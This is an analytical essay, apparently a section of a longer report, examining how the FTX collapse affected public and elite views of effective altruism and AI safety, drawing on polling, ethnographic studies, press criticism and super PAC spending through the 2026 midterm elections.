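Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism for the collapse of FTX to change. A YouGov poll in 2023 suggested that about one American in five had heard of it. Rethink Priorities doubted this and asked people in its own survey to show that they knew what the term meant. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that 3 per cent did so, or about 1 per cent under a stricter test. The results were similar to those of a survey in May 2022, six months before the collapse.

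The checks matter because people often claim to recognise a phrase made of familiar words. Rethink Priorities now tracks public opinion in a survey called Pulse, whose second wave covered about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. In that wave, 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities had made up. Only 1 to 2 per cent could explain effective altruism even loosely. By comparison, 20 per cent said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, who had promoted the movement, and 16 per cent said they had heard of FTX.

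Of those who understood effective altruism, between 65 and 70 per cent had a positive view. People who also knew about FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who didn't. FTX may not explain all of this large gap, because people who remember a bankrupt exchange from 2022 probably read more news and may have seen other criticism of the movement. The groups were also tiny, since 1 per cent of 5,600 people is 56.

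In the first wave, for which Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults in 2024, only nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the respondents who understood it and disliked it. With groups this small, another nine people with a different view could have changed the result completely.

West also described a survey of American university students conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX was in the news almost daily. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. A commenter pointed out that the students were asked only what the term meant and where they had first heard it. Someone who learned about the movement in a philosophy class in 2021 and decided in 2022 that it was a fraud could have answered both questions without mentioning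 FTX.

In late 2023, AnonymousEAForumAccount expected many more people to first hear of effective altruism through the fraud, because of Bankman-Fried's trial and the films and books about him. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Awareness of the movement hardly changed between the two Pulse waves, and awareness of FTX fell by three percentage points. Respondents who hadn't heard of effective altruism were also given a short description of it. In 2025, 57 per cent of them liked the idea and 7 per cent disliked it, which was slightly less favourable than in 2024, mostly because more people were neutral.

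### AI risk in the polls

If so few people knew about effective altruism, FTX could hardly have changed public opinion about AI through the movement's reputation. For example, if 2 per cent of adults understood effective altruism and half of them turned against AI safety rules because of Bankman-Fried, national support would fall by one percentage point. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably miss the change.

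The Pew Research Center, the American pollster, has asked the same question about AI since before FTX collapsed. In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38 per cent in December 2022, about a month after the collapse. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023, when ChatGPT was famous, and was still 50 per cent in June 2025. Concern therefore rose quickly in the year after the collapse, when it should have fallen or grown slowly if the scandal had discredited warnings about AI.

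Pew's question covers every kind of worry, including jobs and privacy, so it can't show whether people took the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. It also doesn't cover rules. A direct test would need answers to the same question about safety measures from just before and just after November 2022. Later polls found high support for regulation. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. On charitable causes more generally, Rethink Priorities found little change in opinion between its 2024 and 2025 waves, despite a change of president in between.

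### Inside the AI safety community

Interviews and ethnography, the close study of a group's habits, can reveal things that polls miss. The best-known ethnographic study of AI safety is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors published in 2024 after working on it together at Princeton. They studied four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI had merged into a single community, held together by shared values and ways of deciding what is true.

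Ahmed and her co-authors thought donors had helped build this community as well as pay for its research. They credited the FTX Future Fund with part of the field's move into the mainstream in 2022, because many of its grants went to groups that recruited people or spread the ideas. They found the community still "going strong" after FTX's bankruptcy. That fits the participation figures, but the study wasn't designed to measure trust. They didn't ask members what they thought of Bankman-Fried, and with no comparison group they couldn't tell how far the ideas would have spread without his money.

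*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as describing a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. As a remedy, the paper proposes that researchers publish their evidence so that outsiders can check it. A community that relies on trust can act quickly, as FTX's Future Fund did with its regrantors, but it may ask too few questions of a wealthy member with a good reputation.

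Money can affect what insiders say as well as whom they trust. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that carried the study, argued in their introduction that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Their complaint concerns the whole AI industry, which includes companies far richer than FTX was.

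Insiders have made some of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions. The mistakes they commonly attributed to the movement included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and support for the leading AI companies. FTX was not among the main themes, even though the interviews began four months after the bankruptcy. The interviewer acknowledged that the choice of experts was biased, and people who had left the field because of the scandal were unlikely to be included.

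Recruitment to AI safety also looked very different from recruitment to effective altruism. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. ChatGPT and the growing number of well-paid jobs probably explain most of this, but the scandal didn't stop thousands of people from wanting to join. Transformer also reports that outsiders are still suspicious of a field that built its own institutions outside the universities.

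The opinions of a few outsiders may matter more than those of the general public. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project, unlike mass movements such as environmentalism, so it depends on officials, academics and company executives taking it seriously. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, though he suspected they overestimated how much anyone outside the movement cared. When a reader asked West whether anybody planned to survey San Francisco Bay Area technology workers or machine-learning researchers, he knew of no such plans. Interviewing a few hundred of these people, or congressional staff, would test the damage to AI safety's reputation better than another national poll in which only about 50 respondents can explain what effective altruism is.

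## Press coverage and campaign filings: the public argument over money and motives

Few Americans can explain effective altruism, but the officials, reporters and donors who argue about AI policy know the term well, and many use it as an accusation. They say AI safety's warnings come from a strange ideology, from a few billionaires, or from the circle that produced Bankman-Fried. Anyone can check some of these claims against campaign filings, because super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But the nonprofits that supply much of a super PAC's money usually don't have to name their own donors, so reporters call that funding dark money.

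### The TESCREAL bundle

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the same journal issue as Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres treated as one tradition. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, singularitarians expect machines to surpass humans, and cosmists hope people will merge with machines and spread through space.

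They traced it to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word *transhumanism*, was president of the British Eugenics Society. In their account, the wish to breed better people became a wish to engineer them, and then to build machines better than any person. They argued that the companies racing to build such machines and the people warning about them both believe the machines will decide humanity's future, and that this belief draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems and badly paid data workers. They also made an argument that holds even if their history is wrong: nobody can properly test a machine that is meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined task.

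The link to cryptocurrency is the Extropians, whose email list included three designers of Bitcoin's forerunners as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the list in the 1990s became public, and he apologised for it. Torres, who once worked alongside researchers on existential risk, has become harsher since the paper. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult", began the case against it with Bankman-Fried, and warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars.

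Shared intellectual roots are weak evidence of a shared purpose. Of the Extropians whom Wikipedia lists as notable, only Wei Dai did original work on both digital money and AI safety. The label also covers people who now oppose each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants AI to advance quickly, and Yudkowsky wants to stop it. Both hope for a future full of advanced technology, but that wouldn't help anyone predict how either man would vote on an AI bill. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Scientists still use the correlation coefficient, although Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed it, were both eugenicists.

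### Who pays the advisers

Reporting on policy staff makes a stronger case because it concerns specific people in specific jobs. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon denied choosing fellows for their beliefs about AI. That December, Politico found that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had similarly helped pay for AI fellows whom a science association placed in Senate offices.

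A fellow can shape a law without receiving instructions. If a senator asks her to suggest five experts for a hearing, she will probably name people she knows and trusts. If she trained in a programme that one donor funded, several of those experts may have trained in it too. The committee then hears a narrower range of views than it realises, though nobody has behaved improperly.

Even people who like the movement worry about this. TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* is a Chinese podcast conversation with the technology journalist Afra, a friend of Buterin's who has attended several AI safety conferences. Afra had seen established Washington think tanks struggle to hire AI analysts because able young people went to groups that effective altruists fund. Those groups paid well and didn't ask anyone to change their beliefs, but many recruits came to share their colleagues' worries after discussing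 them every day. Afra saw no hidden agenda, but thought the bigger question was whether a movement with this much money was discovering the most important problems or helping to decide which problems counted as important.

That criticism applies even if everyone involved is sincere, so it is much harder to answer than a conspiracy theory. It has little to do with cryptocurrency, though, because the money for Horizon's fellows came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

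In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, summed up the complaint in the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". It echoes Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex and implies that people who earn their living from a danger have a reason to exaggerate it. This is a fair point about any group whose donors would lose interest if AI turned out to be safe. Weiss-Blatt's funding map seems to show how much money is involved, but it counts some transfers more than once, and most of the money on it did not come from cryptocurrency.

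Sacks's financial interests are likewise a good reason to check his claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. The New York Times reported at the end of that month that he still held stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI, and he denied wrongdoing. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

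### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of warnings on X that received more than 173 million views. Within days the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for ways to control the pace of development, and a backlash had begun. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the administration feared falling behind China and hurting the stock market, and that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to laws.

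Critics on the left joined in for different reasons. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, by the site's founder Josh Marshall, mentions that Coxon had spent formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas" and was troubled that so many people predicting disaster held them. But he refused to conclude from this that AI was safe. Three weeks later, in the site's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he found it bizarre that an industry could call its product both inevitable and quite likely to kill everyone. He noted that people with these beliefs were common among both the builders and the critics of AI.

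Nafeez Ahmed's *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), published by Byline Times in Britain, accused AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. This is a serious possibility. If a safety audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a rival with $100 million. A large company could therefore sincerely support the audit and still profit from it. The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of whom it favours than anyone's philosophy. A licence that every developer must buy protects large companies, while a rule that applies only above a very high level of training spending spares small ones.

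Conservative writers made more use of FTX. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) is half right about the money. Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic, but the shares carried no vote and FTX's estate has since sold them. The "spiritual" claim is weaker still, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety before Bankman-Fried invested.

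*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) compares people working on AI safety to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and identifies people who moved from that work into AI safety. It objects to proposals that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It also criticizes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose chief executive has supported open borders. The objection to evaluators deserves an answer, because an official with access to every leading model would have real power. The chief executive's views on immigration are irrelevant unless they affect METR's tests, and nobody has shown that they do.

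The most detailed claim about money concerned METR. Kevin Bass, an independent researcher, argued on X that Moskovitz paid for METR and other safety groups while holding a large stake in Anthropic, so their supposedly independent evaluations served his investment. A nonprofit now holds that stake, and an investor in Anthropic would normally want lenient tests of its models. The claim therefore can't easily explain why METR would exaggerate the danger, which is what most of its critics accuse it of. Comparing METR's results for Anthropic's models with a government institute's results would be a much better check on METR's independence.

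### Who was posting?

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had circulated for a long time, and their use increased sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

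Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with an interest in the outcome. They included the White House, Innovation Council Action, Leading the Future (a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules) and its funder Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a well-funded influence campaign applied to the accusers as well as their targets.

His data support that conclusion better than they support central coordination. A thread with 173 million views would have set off a burst of criticism even if none of the critics had ever spoken to each other. Because he searched for people attacking AI safety, his sample can't show how its defenders behaved in the same weeks. To his credit, he reported that some of the heaviest posters, including the health blogger Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left.

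Payments would be better evidence than timing. In November his publication, Model Republic, estimated in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to post links to articles, most of which favoured the industry and some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of the others disclosed nothing, so the evidence that they were paid for is circumstantial.

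### Bankman-Fried's primaries

Campaign spending connected cryptocurrency wealth to people in AI safety well before these arguments. In 2022 Bankman-Fried was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent over $20 million in Democratic primaries, mostly on candidates who promised to prepare for pandemics. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, who was running for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and many effective altruists donated to his campaign or volunteered for it.

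Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, an unusually large sum for a House primary, and the spending itself became an issue. Rival candidates jointly criticised the Democrats' main House super PAC, to which Bankman-Fried had given $6 million, for also backing Flynn. Flynn, who said he had never met Bankman-Fried, won about 18 per cent of the vote and lost to Andrea Salinas, who won about twice as much. Protect Our Future had spent nearly $800 for each of his 13,000 or so votes.

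The filings are as consistent with Bankman-Fried sincerely caring about pandemics as with him trying to buy a friendly vote on cryptocurrency. Flynn had shown little interest in cryptocurrency, but Bankman-Fried was lobbying Congress over cryptocurrency rules that year, so he probably had both motives for his political giving as a whole.

The filings were also unreliable about who the donors were. Two FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme that made political donations in their names with money from Alameda. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for donations to both parties. In the summer of 2022, FEC records therefore listed several individuals as donors of money that came largely from one source. The estate later asked both politicians and charities to return donations.

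### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

Cryptocurrency companies stayed involved in politics after FTX collapsed. Coinbase, an exchange, Ripple, a payments company, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) became the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that backs candidates who want lighter cryptocurrency rules. Fairshake and its affiliates put up to $200 million into the 2024 elections and supported candidates from both parties. Their advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. In Ohio they helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. In 2025 Congress passed the first major cryptocurrency law, which covers stablecoins, coins meant to keep a steady value.

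Leading the Future copied Fairshake's design in August 2025. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) listed what the two had in common.

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Lighter cryptocurrency rules | Lighter AI rules, one national law in place of state laws |
| Structure | Super PACs for each party | Super PACs for each party, plus nonprofits |
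| Spokesman | Josh Vlasto, since 2023 | Josh Vlasto |
| Donors to both | a16z, Ron Conway | a16z, Ron Conway |
| Other large donors | Coinbase, Ripple | Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, Perplexity |

Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and Democratic donor, gave Fairshake $500,000 and then broke with it in 2024 over its attack on Brown. A year later he joined the same partners again, this time on AI. The largest shared donor is a16z. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses FEC records, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million.

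Not all of a16z's money counts as cryptocurrency money. The firm runs some of the world's largest cryptocurrency funds, but it also made money from companies such as Facebook, and Andreessen was rich from the web browser Netscape before bitcoin existed. Its money is therefore mixed, like Tallinn's fortune. Leading the Future did clearly take its method and its spokesman from cryptocurrency.

The network had raised over $140 million by its own count, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but by 6 November the FEC had recorded only $27.9 million of spending on candidates by pro-industry super PACs. Some of the difference was held by nonprofits or was still in the bank. The main super PAC had $31.5 million in the middle of the year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another $25 million that Brockman had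 planned to give never came. He told OpenAI's staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

### AI safety's own campaign money

Supporters of AI safety built a similar network of political groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First, whose nonprofit works with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, including $20 million early in 2026. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive also gave $1 million to a super PAC. Carson told Newsday that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift, and that the contest was between "two philosophical movements". Nonprofits don't have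 to publish their donors, so the FEC's records don't show how much of the $30 million came from AI safety's usual funders.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that total spending on AI safety's side reached $48 million by October, including donations from individual researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Gage's figure of $44.4 million covers only super PACs, and some of that money came from people with a different agenda. Guardrails Alliance, for example, has support from teachers' unions as well as technology workers, and Gage classes it as populist because its main concern is who controls AI, not whether humans could lose control of it.

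At least two donors on this side made money in cryptocurrency. Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money had influenced most candidates' positions.

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, is the larger donor. His super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent nearly $2 million on Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The American Prospect puts Larsen's spending at $3.5 million. These amounts are 4 to 8 per cent of the $44.4 million that Gage counts. The $22.5 million reported in Singh's *Ripple Chairman & Democratic Megadonor Chris Larsen Donated $22.5M* (2026) covers all his federal donations,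 many of which may have had nothing to do with AI.

Larsen's company, Ripple, funded Fairshake, while Larsen used his own money and super PAC to support stricter AI rules. He has also invested in Anthropic, but his recent demands make it hard to believe that he supports those rules to protect his shares. In KQED's *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI* (2026), he wanted to "shut down all the data centers" until the government regulated AI, which would stop Anthropic's business. McCormick (2026) reported in *Chris Larsen* that Larsen called in December for an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

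### The Manhattan primary

Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had written an AI safety law, was the only candidate both sides fought hard over in the primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. That $19 million was about two-fifths of the safety side's total for the whole cycle, as counted by Gage. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future campaigned on an issue other than its own, attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded.

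Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom forecasters had expected to win and whom the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed with $10 million. Lasher told both sets of AI donors that he would take no cues from either, then promised much the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future could say it had beaten a prominent enemy, although the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. The safety side lost despite outspending its opponents by more than two to one. That fits what happened to Flynn, but these are only two races, and other things favoured the winner in both.

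### November 2026

In the general election, Democrats won control of Congress, and the industry's money did badly wherever the result was in doubt.

| Network | Result in November |
|---|---|
| Fairshake | Lost three of its four competitive races |
| Leading the Future | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | All four of the Democrats Gage names won; four of the five Republicans lost |
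| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Fairshake announced that its side had won 86 of 93 races over the whole cycle. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of those wins came from small sums spent on candidates who were certain or likely to win anyway. By her count, about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates. The most expensive failure was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

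Leading the Future's biggest general election bet was on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry. But most of the Republicans Public First backed had also lost.

Party explains most of the results in the table. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so groups that supported Democrats or opposed Republicans were likely to look successful. Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. His defeat is more interesting because a national swing towards Democrats can't explain it. Gage also counts local votes on data centres, in which the industry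 lost 40 of 41. Those votes are better evidence that the public had turned against the industry, since no candidate's party was on the ballot. They are weaker evidence about AI safety, because voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills and noise.

Two Senate races show that the label "crypto" is a poor guide to a donor's position on AI. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent nearly $13.5 million helping the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, the only Republican on Gage's list whom Public First backed successfully. In Ohio, Fairshake supported the Republican senator Jon Husted, while Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together worked against him. Fairshake chose its candidates for their views on cryptocurrency, so it ended up on the same side as AI safety donors in Nebraska and on the opposite side in Ohio.

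### Association and influence

Almost any two people or groups in this story can be linked in a few steps. Dream NYC, a super PAC allied with Public First, has donors who work at Jane Street, and Bankman-Fried worked there before founding FTX. A critic could use these facts to connect Public First to FTX without saying anything about what either organization did.

Showing influence requires a payment, a decision the payer wanted, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic meets the first condition, but nobody has identified a decision he changed. The case for influence is stronger for the Horizon fellows, because they helped write policy in offices that might have had no AI adviser without them. Fairshake spent money and Congress passed a law it wanted, but Congress might have passed the law anyway.

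Donors can also influence politicians they don't fund. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send other politicians a signal. If Leading the Future spends $8 million against Bores, a state legislator in Ohio may decide not to introduce an AI bill. Her decision would not appear in any campaign filing. Eliosoff gave money because he feared this kind of deterrence.

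Researchers could look for that silence by listing every state legislator who sponsored an AI bill before August 2025, when Leading the Future started, and counting how many sponsored another one afterwards. They could then compare legislators who were planning to run for Congress with those who weren't, since a federal super PAC is a greater threat to the first group. A sharper drop in that group would suggest that the prospect of the super PAC's spending deterred them, even in a year when its candidates lost.
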